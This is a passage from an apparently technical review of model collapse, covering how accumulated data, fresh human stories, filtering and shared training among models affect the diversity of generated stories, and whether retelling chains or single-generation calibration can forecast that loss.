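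whereas replacement multiplies $H$ by $1-1/n$ every time. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total loss stays small. With 100 stories per batch on 100 themes, $H$ ends at about 0.984 instead of 0. No theme can disappear from the pool, because the original stories never leave it. Dey and Donoho show in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) that the same constant limits the growth of error in a broad class of statistical models.

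A similar result holds for iterated learning, where chains of samplers forget the original because every learner sees the same amount of data. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) proved that a chain can keep the original hypothesis indefinitely, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. The required amount grows only with the logarithm of the learner's position, so the 10,000th learner needs at most about twice as much as the 100th.

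Accumulating data stops drift, but it only delays a loss that always goes in the same direction. In the earlier example of sampling at a temperature of 0.5, the share of happy endings rose from 60 to 99.8 percent in four generations. If each new batch is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it, happy endings make up 87 percent of the fourth batch and 75 percent of the whole pool. Both shares keep rising towards 100 percent.

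### How many fresh human stories

Developers can also add new human stories in every generation. Gilestro calculated the level at which diversity stabilizes if each model learns only from $n$ stories by its predecessor and $m$ new human ones.

To see where the result comes from, pick two stories from the corpus and trace their origins back through the generations. At each step, the chance that both are copies of the same earlier story is about $1/n$. The chance that at least one of them is a fresh human story is about $2m/n$, as long as human stories are a small minority. If the two stories turn out to be copies of the same one, their themes match. If a fresh human story turns up first, their themes differ as often as those of two random human stories. Diversity therefore settles at a fraction

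$$\frac{H}{H_{\text{human}}}\approx\frac{2m/n}{1/n+2m/n}=\frac{2m}{2m+1}$$

of the human level. The size of the corpus cancels out, so what matters is the number of human stories, not their share. One per generation preserves 67 percent of the diversity, and ten preserve 95 percent. Xie and Hu describe an upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data that depends on the task. Gilestro's curve has no such threshold, so any limit reflects how much loss someone is willing to accept.

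But $H$ hardly registers rare themes, which need far more human data:

| Fresh human stories per generation | Share of human $H$ preserved | Chance that they include a theme found in 1 of 10,000 stories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 99.998% | 95% |

It takes 10,000 human stories for such a theme to appear once per generation on average. Preserving the theme may take more, because a single copy can still disappear when the next model samples from the corpus.

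The human data must also cover the subject it is meant to preserve. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of using the same amount of real data. Concentrating it on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it over all ten preserved 7 percent. Adding human news articles would therefore do little to preserve unusual kinds of fiction.

The rule that only the number matters depends on the model copying without bias. Suppose again that 60 percent of human stories end happily and that models sample endings at a temperature of 0.5, with no accumulation. If a tenth of each training corpus is human, sad endings settle at about 4 percent of the corpus instead of 40. If half is human, they settle at 25 percent. The share of human data matters here because the model's bias shifts the proportions by the same amount whatever the size of the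 corpus. Gilestro's image autoencoder, which favoured common pictures, also needed about 10 percent real data, compared with 5 percent in the copying model.

### What a single human example can do

In May 2026, *Physical Review Letters* published a proof that adding one new human data point in every generation can prevent model collapse, even if the amount of synthetic data is unlimited. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, studied exponential families, a group of simple distributions that includes bell curves and coin flips. When such a model learns only from its own output, the averages it has learned wander at random until they reach an extreme and stay there. Outside data can keep them from getting stuck.

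If the human share of happy endings is $q$ and each generation includes $m$ human stories, their general formula implies that the model's share $x$ follows the distribution

$$P(x)\propto x^{2mq-1}(1-x)^{2m(1-q)-1}.$$

With $q=0.5$ and one human story per generation, this distribution is flat, so in the long run the model is as likely to write 5 percent happy endings as 50 percent. Its average $H$ is 0.33, two thirds of the human value of 0.50, which matches Gilestro's formula. "Preventing collapse" here means that the model doesn't stay on one ending forever, which is much weaker than preserving the human mix.

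When human endings are evenly split, the formula gives $m$ fresh human stories the same effect as a Beta prior with $\gamma=m$ in the earlier model of learners who infer a proportion. Jangjoo and colleagues show that a prior can prevent collapse without outside data in some models but not in others. They caution that their assumptions differ greatly from the conditions under which large neural networks operate.

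A result from November 2026 sets a higher standard. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, asked when a model recovers the human distribution completely. In their setting, the data accumulate, each new batch mixes human and synthetic examples, and the developer can't tell them apart. For a bell curve, the model recovers the true distribution if and only if

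$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\alpha_t)\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the expected synthetic share of the new batch, $n_t$ is the batch's size and $N_{t+1}$ is the size of the pool after adding it. Each term is the share of fresh human data in the pool. With batches of equal size, any fixed human share is enough. The share can even shrink towards zero, provided that it shrinks slowly.

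However, recovery may take an impractical amount of data when most of each batch is synthetic. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error in the estimated average falls at the same rate as with human data alone. At 90 percent synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 percent about $10^{15}$ times as much. In experiments with a diffusion model that generated small pictures, larger synthetic shares also slowed improvement, but with a large share the pictures eventually stopped improving.

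These results are hard to apply directly to stories. Gilestro's learner copies perfectly. Turgeman and Tirer's bell curve has only a centre and a spread, so it has no separate rare themes to lose. In all three theories, models sample from exactly the distribution they have learned, without the low temperatures or preference tuning that narrow real models' stories.

### Which human data

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether the kind of human data matters. In each generation, they chose one of four small base models, fine-tuned a fresh copy on 4,000 texts from an accumulating pool, and then added some of the model's texts and some new human ones to the pool. With a large collection of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when a sixteenth of each addition was synthetic. The losses grew as the synthetic share rose to a half, then levelled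 off.

For the main experiment, the researchers sorted tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Synthetic text made up an eighth of each addition to the training data in one chain and a quarter in the other. After 20 generations, they measured the diversity and quality of the output relative to the first model's.

Clusters with high lexical diversity, whose texts shared few word sequences, tended to lose more quality and diversity. Clusters with high semantic diversity, measured as the average embedding distance between texts, tended to lose less of both, but this association was less consistent. Lexical diversity was a significant predictor in 11 of 18 analyses, and semantic diversity in 5. Across all 1,600 chains combined, semantic diversity predicted smaller losses of quality, but not of diversity. Higher-quality human texts were associated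 with smaller losses of both.

These are correlations, and the study doesn't establish why the two kinds of diversity differ. Varied wording for similar content may give a small model more surface detail to learn from the same number of examples. If the pattern holds for fiction, which the researchers didn't test, a corpus of different plots would protect a training loop better than a corpus of similar plots in varied language.

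Kovač and colleagues also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together. Of 21 significant links between human data and later losses, only three were between data of one kind and losses in another. This fits Gilestro's finding that real data protect only the topics they cover. In another experiment, with tweets by US senators, the subject remained politics, but neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones from both the left and the right, so human data didn't stop the range of opinion from narrowing.

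### Choosing what the next model learns from

Developers often train only on outputs that a program, another model or a person has judged good. Such a filter preserved much of the variety of sentence constructions in the LLaMA experiment described earlier. But Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* that selection can also destroy diversity, even if the data accumulate.

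In their theory, a model fits a bell curve to the pool and generates new examples. A verifier adds only those closest to a target, such as a point typical of its own small collection of real data. As this repeats, the pool's average moves to the target and its variance shrinks to zero.

Suppose stories differ in how happy they are, and the filter keeps the half closest to the average. The middle half of a bell curve has 14 percent of the full curve's variance. If the selected stories replace the old ones, 14 percent of the variance remains after one generation and 2 percent after two. If each generation adds an equal batch of selected stories to the old ones, 57 percent remains after the first generation and 14 percent after the tenth. Accumulation slows the loss, as it did with low-temperature sampling, but doesn't stop it.

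Even if every story that passes the filter is excellent, diversity falls because the filter applies the same narrow standard to all of them. Qiao and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which selecting by human preference also eliminated variance. The risk of losing diversity is greater if people who compare answers favour familiar text, as *Verbalized Sampling* found.

Qiao and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by using a broader standard. They considered institutions such as hospitals, which may each have unrepresentative data that they can't share, and built a common reference from several collections without exchanging the data. The filter in the LLaMA experiment may have worked relatively well because a passage on any subject can be clear and consistent. Another option is to judge stories together, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos did by rewarding variety within sets of ten stories.

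### Models that learn from one another

Text on the web comes from many models, so developers may train their models on competitors' outputs as well as their own. Wu, Zhou and Su treat these models as a network in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026). In their theory, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source of data. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing, as long as the model that wrote the text learned only from stable sources.

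Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, tested a small network of this kind. They gave two copies of Llama 3.2 1B a shared collection of books, plus science questions for one copy and maths problems for the other. Over 15 generations, the models trained on a mixture of this original material and both models' outputs. When half of the training data was synthetic, each model became much better at predicting answers to the other's questions and stayed about as good at its own. The researchers also compared the two models' outputs using embeddings:

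| Texts to continue | Similarity without synthetic data, first → last generation | Similarity with half synthetic data, first → last generation |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 |
| Maths problems | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 |
| Books | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.64 |

Exchanging outputs made the models more alike on the specialised questions. On books, which are closest to stories, most of the increase in similarity also occurred without any exchange, probably because both models kept training on the same collection. These figures compare the models with each other and don't measure whether either model's own writing became less varied.

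A few companies supply most of the AI market, so one model's text might dominate a shared corpus. Liu and Han (2026), in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, simulated this with eight small base models. In each generation, all eight wrote texts for a common pool, and the researchers fine-tuned fresh copies of each model on it. They varied Phi-2's share of the pool from an equal eighth to 90 percent.

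Phi-2 didn't pull the other models towards its own writing, even when it wrote 90 percent of the pool. All eight models changed in much the same way, dropping common words such as "the" and "of". With equal shares, these words fell from 211 to 78 per thousand over five generations. With Phi-2 at 90 percent, the group changed more slowly and ended about two and a half generations behind, because Phi-2 was changing slowly and kept supplying text typical of an earlier stage.

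The shared direction came from the software settings, which penalised words that had already appeared in a text. In a version without these penalties, common words became more frequent and the models began to repeat themselves. Human text slowed the change without altering its direction. The models changed 20 percent less when human text made up a quarter of the pool, and 42 percent less when it made up half, than they did with a pool that was half Phi-2. Each figure comes from a single run.

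Whether the eight models became more alike depends on the measure. The average distance between the eight fell by about four fifths with one embedding model but hardly changed with another. The share of distinct four-word sequences in each model's output stayed at or above 0.94, so measuring only repetition would not have revealed the shared change in style.

Liu and Han suggest that a dominant model might have more influence if training continued from the previous weights, as it did in Vu and colleagues' experiment. They contrast their result with that of Hodel and West's *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), where using fewer models sped up the collapse. Hodel and West divided a fixed corpus among models that each trained only on their own part. Liu and Han kept the number of models the same and changed only each model's share of the common pool.

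### The dispute over realistic conditions

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, appear to contradict the reassuring results about mixing in human data. They proved that even 1 percent synthetic data can eventually stop larger training sets from improving a model. Their main proof concerns linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. With plentiful data, synthetic examples add an error of about

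$$\zeta\approx p^2\Delta,$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $\Delta$ measures how far the synthetic pattern differs from the real one. More data can't remove this error if both stay the same.

The error may still be tiny. If 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, the error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with only synthetic data. The theory also assumes that the synthetic data stays equally flawed however large the training set becomes. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, each new model learns from more human data and produces better synthetic data, so the error can shrink to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues report that their experiments with GPT-2 models, trained on short stories written by another language model, support their theory. However, the theory predicts test error, not the variety of stories.

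Schaeffer, Kazdan and two co-authors argue that much of the alarm about collapse comes from unrealistic experiments and inconsistent definitions. They found eight meanings of "model collapse" in 28 papers. Some concern average error or the benefit of more data, and another concerns false material appearing. Three are directly relevant to story diversity: variance shrinking to zero, whole categories disappearing or blurring together, and rare data disappearing.

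Distance from the original and loss of spread can diverge even in a simple example. When each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the distance from the original grows because the average wanders, not because the spread shrinks. Averaging over many runs can also hide the loss of spread. With a standard unbiased estimate of variance, the average variance across runs stays constant, yet in almost every single run the variance shrinks to zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues for defining collapse by what happens in a single run, since developers can't afford to train a large model many times.

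Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation more realistic than replacement, because existing data stays on the internet after a model is trained. Three of these four researchers also helped write the studies in favour of accumulation, but others have found supporting evidence. Vu and colleagues found in published accounts of the Llama, GPT and Phi models that developers had reused old data for new versions, although reports since 2023 give few details. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their argument to pretraining, the initial training on a very large corpus, and fine-tuning may be different.

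They also calculate that if models only copied at random, a corpus the size of the web would take trillions of generations to lose all its diversity. As the drift example showed, a large corpus protects common themes but not the rarest ones. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they expect some rare data to disappear, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

### What is known about deployed models

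Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, an article about the *Physical Review Letters* paper, reported that no deployed AI system had undergone model collapse. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models keep improving dramatically, although developers still commonly train them on uncurated data.

But a model can improve overall while its stories become less varied. Even a test of how well it predicts human fiction could fail to show that rare themes have disappeared. If a model needed one extra bit per token to predict stories on a theme found in 1 of 10,000 stories, its average prediction error would rise by only 0.0001 bits per token.

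## Can a retelling chain forecast recursive training?

A retelling experiment needs only a model and some stories, while ten rounds of recursive training require training ten new models, each on its own corpus. An accurate forecast based on retelling would save much of that work. The simplest forecast is that the more original content agents lose when they retell stories, the more diversity a training loop will lose.

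### One rate of loss, three outcomes

Suppose a corpus has 100 equally common themes. Before each of 20 rounds of training, AI rewriting replaces a random 5 percent of the stories. Each new model then reproduces the themes of its corpus in exactly the right proportions, so there is no drift. After 20 rounds, $0.95^{20}$ or 36 percent of the original content is left. If $w$ is this surviving share, $p_i$ the original share of theme $i$, and $q_i$ its share among the replacements, the theme ends up with a share of

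$$w\,p_i+(1-w)\,q_i.$$

The result depends on where the replacements go:

| Themes of the replacements | Original content left | Final $H$ (0.99 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 100 themes | 36% | 0.58 |
| Ten of the 100, equally often | 36% | 0.95 |
| All 100, equally often | 36% | 0.99 |

Someone who measured only retention would make the same forecast for all three rows. To predict $H$, they would also need the values of $q_i$. They could estimate these by running retelling chains from many different stories and recording the theme of each final version.

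Even a good estimate may not stay accurate, because training can change the model that does the rewriting. Suppose 60 percent of stories end happily, and a model with the same preference rewrites them at a temperature of 0.5, which makes 69 percent of its endings happy. If this model does every round of rewriting, 66 percent of the corpus ends happily after 20 rounds, and the share can never pass 69 percent. If each newly trained model does the next round instead, the share reaches 72 percent after 20 rounds and keeps rising towards 100 percent. Both corpora retain the same amount of original content. Because the model in a retelling chain never changes, the chain could forecast only the first result.

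### Where a forecast would go wrong

The last column of this table shows how each difference between the processes would bias a forecast that uses the content lost in retelling to predict lost diversity.

| | Retelling chain | Recursive training | Forecast of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Usually one text | A whole corpus | Too high for common themes, too low for one-off stories |
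| What changes | The text | The text and the weights | Too low if lost themes also fade from the weights |
| Instruction | Often asks for changes or a summary | Training rewards a close match to the corpus | Too high if the instruction causes the changes |
| Randomness | The choice of words in each version | Also which stories the model writes, and sometimes random numbers that all texts share | Too low |
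| Outside data | Usually none after the first text | Often old corpora and fresh human data | Too high |
| What researchers measure | Often retention | Diversity | Retention alone is irrelevant |

These errors needn't cancel out, and their sizes depend on the experiment. An agent told to pass on only the important parts of a story will lose many details. A model trained on complete stories has no such instruction, so the forecast would greatly overestimate the loss. If the agents had to copy each story word for word, they would lose almost nothing, and the forecast would miss any loss from training.

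A chain that carries one story has no equivalent of corpus size, which sets the speed of drift. For simple distributions that each generation refits to $n$ samples from the last, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the probability that the variance is still above a given small level after $k$ generations falls roughly in proportion to $e^{-k/(4n)}$. Corpus size also mattered in the LLaMA experiment by Guo, Wu and Yiu, where compositionality peaked in generation 3 with 50,000 passages per generation but in generation 1 or 2 with 5,000.

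The effect of shared random numbers is even harder to foresee from a single story. Liu and Han point out that no test on one text from a fixed model could reveal the problem, because it appears only in comparisons between texts. Before any training, 6 to 9 percent of the texts that five models wrote with a shared seed opened with the same three words as another text. With separate seeds, the figure was at most 0.3 percent.

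### Temperature as a test

Researchers have varied temperature in both retelling chains and recursive training, which allows a rough check of the simple forecast. A higher temperature strengthened attraction in narrow rewriting tasks and made facts disappear faster in repeated translation. If lost content predicted lost diversity, a higher temperature should also make recursive training lose more diversity.

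The training results point the other way. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on its own output for nine generations, starting with text from five books. The temperature used to generate the training text varied between chains, but every model wrote its test texts with the same settings. At a temperature of 0.70, all the measures of word diversity fell. At 1.25, they all rose. In between, the answer depended on the measure:

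| Measure | What it depends on | Rises above a temperature of about |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy | The share of the most common word | 0.93 |
| Collision entropy | The chance that two random words are the same | 0.96 |
| Shannon entropy | The shares of all words | 1.00 |
| Richness | The number of different words | 1.04 |

Collision entropy is $-\log_2(1-H)$, where $H$ is the index applied to words instead of themes. At a temperature of 1, it rose by 0.94 bits, so the chance that two random words matched fell by almost half. But the number of different words in texts of equal length fell by 43 percent. A forecast of "diversity" could therefore be right or wrong about the same model, depending on whether "diversity" means even word use or a large vocabulary.

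The rise at high temperatures isn't necessarily an improvement, since a model that chose words at random would score very well. Srivastava cites a proof by Marchi and colleagues (2024) that, unless enough fresh data arrive in each round, a closed training loop with a temperature other than 1 ends with the model producing either only a few outputs or all outputs equally often. In Hodel and West's *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, temperatures of 1 and 2 generally improved the models' performance and 0.5 made almost no difference, but this result doesn't cover variety.

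Lost content thus gives the wrong direction for the effect of temperature on training. The variety of sentences within a retelling chain gives a better one, because it also tends to rise with temperature. But it says little about the size of the effect. Suppose a model prefers happy endings 60 percent of the time, chooses a new ending whenever it writes, and applies the temperature directly to that choice:

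| Temperature | Happy endings from a fixed model, at any step | Happy endings after nine generations of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 58% | 51% |

Retraining compounds the effect of temperature, as in the earlier example of repeated low-temperature sampling.

### How far the analogy holds

The mathematics supports the analogy. If developers always fine-tune the same base model in the same way, training on one corpus and generating the next is a fixed, partly random transformation, as rewriting a text is. The sequence of corpora is then a Markov chain, so the earlier result about rewriting applies, and training can't add information about the original corpus. If each round continues from the previous weights instead, the same reasoning applies to the sequence of weights.

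Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment fits this description. The influence of the starting text appeared to fade, since compositionality finished at almost the same value whether a chain started with ordinary or artificial text. They interpret this as convergence to a shared prior. The evidence is suggestive, but compositionality in the chains that started with ordinary text was still falling quickly, from 0.38 in generation 7 to 0.31 in generation 10, so the chains may have reached similar values without having reached an endpoint.

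The link between model collapse and iterated learning has been described as a structural correspondence rather than a mathematical equivalence. One reason is that nobody has worked out when fine-tuning resembles drawing a hypothesis from a Bayesian posterior. This gap affects the theorem about convergence to the prior but not the result about information.

The main problem with using a retelling chain to forecast recursive training is that two Markov chains can both lose information about their starting points and still behave very differently. Only recursive training involves learning, as *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* points out. For instance, a model may shorten every story when asked for a summary, yet learn to write long stories when trained on long ones.

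Forecasting is difficult even within a single retelling chain. For the same paper's 500-step rephrasing chains, the researchers used the first 250 steps to estimate the probability of moving from one common sentence to another. These probabilities predicted moderately well how long each sentence would take to return in the second half, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.73. But the long-run frequencies they implied matched the sentence frequencies in the second half slightly less well than the first-half frequencies did, and the chains still hadn't settled after 500 steps.

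Broad properties of a text may be easier to predict. Perez and colleagues estimated attractors from the first ten steps of their chains and judged by eye, from graphs, that these estimates matched the texts after 50 steps. But one step was not enough to predict the outcome. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic.

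The direction of a model's preferences is the most plausible thing to carry over from retelling to training. A model that turns sad endings into happy ones more often than the reverse may well also favour happy endings when it writes stories for a training corpus. This is an assumption, because the retelling and training experiments used different models, texts and measures. It also requires the same sampling settings in both processes, since settings such as a penalty on repeated words can themselves determine the direction of change.

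The direction alone isn't enough to predict how fast a theme will decline, where the decline will stop or how much a larger corpus would slow it. Those depend on how training changes a model, which a retelling chain doesn't measure.

### Forecasting from one generation of training

A more direct method is to measure that response. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) used separate one-generation training runs to forecast what would happen over six rounds.

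The researchers distinguished a rare kind of example from its core, meaning its most typical members. In their main picture experiment, the common kind was T-shirts and the rare kind was bags. Each model learned from 128 examples, some real and some generated by the previous model. In some experiments, they also added random noise to the generated examples before training. They counted a loop as a failure if, after six rounds, the model produced core examples less than half as often as they occurred in the real data.

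To make a forecast, they first ran a few pilot chains and saved the outputs. They used these to build many training sets with different numbers of rare examples, trained a new model on each, and recorded how often it produced the rare kind and its core. The results gave the probability of moving from one number of rare examples to another in one generation. Chaining these probabilities six times gave the risk of failure.

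A version with only two states shows how this works. Suppose a model trained on a corpus that contains a theme has a 10 percent chance of losing it, and fresh human stories give a lost theme a 2 percent chance of returning in each generation. If $x_t$ is the probability that the theme is present, then

$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+0.02\,(1-x_t).$$

Starting from $x_0=1$, the theme has a 45 percent chance of being absent after six generations.

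The researchers fixed their forecasts before running the full chains, which makes the test more convincing. They tried ten kinds of generative model on simple two-dimensional data. For nine, the forecast risk of losing the core was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, a standard version of the diffusion method DDIM, the average error was 16.4 points. Its models kept changing in a way the one-generation runs hadn't captured, and by the sixth round 47 percent of its samples on the rare side were outliers.

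Without added noise, the average error for pictures was 3.4 points. The method also required training fewer models than interpolating between full chains run in some of the settings. Its average error was 4.0 points after training 5,694 models, compared with 6.4 points after 18,816 for interpolation.

The picture experiment also showed a loss that counting themes would miss. In one setting with added noise, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags after six rounds, but typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise had turned some T-shirts into shapes that the classifier labelled as bags, and had made real bags less typical. Similarly, ghost stories might remain 5 percent of a corpus while the most characteristic ones disappeared.

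The forecasts depended heavily on measuring responses under the right conditions. When Zhang and colleagues used responses measured without noise to forecast that setting, they predicted a 9 percent risk of failure, but the observed risk was 35 percent. If one change to the training loop can cause such a large error, measurements from a different process, such as retelling, are unlikely to predict risks accurately.

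The method hasn't been tested on text, and 128 examples is far from a realistic corpus. It also relies partly on later generations, because the pilot chains for the two-dimensional data ran for five rounds. Still, it could be adapted to stories by training small models on corpora with known numbers of stories on each theme and counting the themes they produce.

### What repeated generation reveals about training data

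Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, also used repeated generation by a fixed model, but to help determine whether the model had seen a particular text or picture during training.

For language models, researchers had the model continue a passage. They then dropped the oldest words from the prompt, added the new ones and repeated the process until none of the original passage remained. For pictures, the model partly regenerated its own last output at each step. Examples from the training data drifted less from their starting point than unseen examples did.

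The drift was mostly toward the training set. In small image models trained for the purpose, unseen pictures moved 1.5 to 2 times as far as training pictures, and more than 90 percent of the unseen ones ended up closer to the training set than they began. In another test, the researchers hid 60 percent of a picture, let a larger model regenerate it repeatedly, and compared the result with the original and ten other pictures of the same kind. The original was the closest match 31 percent of the time if it came from the training set and 7 percent if it didn't, compared with 9 percent expected by chance.

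Adding information from these sequences improved existing tests for detecting training data in 118 of 122 combinations of test and model. When set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unseen texts, one simple test on the language model Pythia-6.9B identified 24 percent of training texts, up from 13 percent. Using the same number of model calls on separate, slightly altered copies of an example generally helped less, so repetition itself seems to matter.

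These results support the idea that repeated generation reveals what a model has learned. But if the same pattern holds when a model rewrites a story, a famous tale from its training data may survive many more retellings than a new one. High retention would then suggest that the model had memorised the story, not that it would preserve the variety of a corpus. Researchers could reduce the effect of memorisation by using stories written after the model's training data was collected.

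Łapacz and Pawlak contrast their method with the study of model collapse, because their method follows one example through one model. It doesn't predict what the next model will learn. But developers could repeat it with each new model in a training loop to see whether the same unseen stories drift towards different themes.

### From a published rewrite to a training corpus

Outside the laboratory, retold stories can become training data. Someone asks a model to rewrite a story, edits the result and publishes it. Readers share some versions and ignore others, and writers borrow phrases or plots from the ones they like. Later, a developer collects the surviving pages and trains a new model on them.

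In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) divide the social part of this process into generation, selection, uptake and persistence. They argue that the social part can change a community's language even if nobody retrains a model, and that it determines what future training data will contain. Their paper is conceptual and they don't measure diversity, but they cite estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 and about 14 percent of the text in United Nations press releases by late that year.

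By August 2026, about 24 percent of the web pages that automated programs can collect contained text that AI had written or edited, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The estimate is based on more than 5 million pages and corrected for AI detectors' errors. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 11.6 percent on the most central websites, which many other important sites link to, and 27.5 percent on the least central. The amount of AI text in a corpus therefore depends partly on which sites a developer prefers.

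These figures can't simply replace the 5 percent in the 100-theme example, because they include pages that AI edited only in part, and because a new AI-written page adds to the web without removing an older human one. But they do give a rough upper limit on the drop in $H$. If stories on one theme replaced 24 percent of a corpus with 100 equally common themes, $H$ would fall from 0.99 to 0.93. A larger drop would require more AI text, further rounds of narrowing or a loss of variety in the human stories.

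The published collection will be more varied than the model's raw output if readers mostly share unusual stories, and less varied if they prefer familiar ones. A retelling chain leaves out this selection because it passes every version to the next agent, so its forecast of diversity loss could be too high or too low.

The human stories may change too. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a study in which words typical of language models became more frequent in unscripted speech after the release of ChatGPT, and brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them. If the same happens with plots, fresh human data will protect a training loop less well than the formulas imply, because they assume a fixed human distribution.
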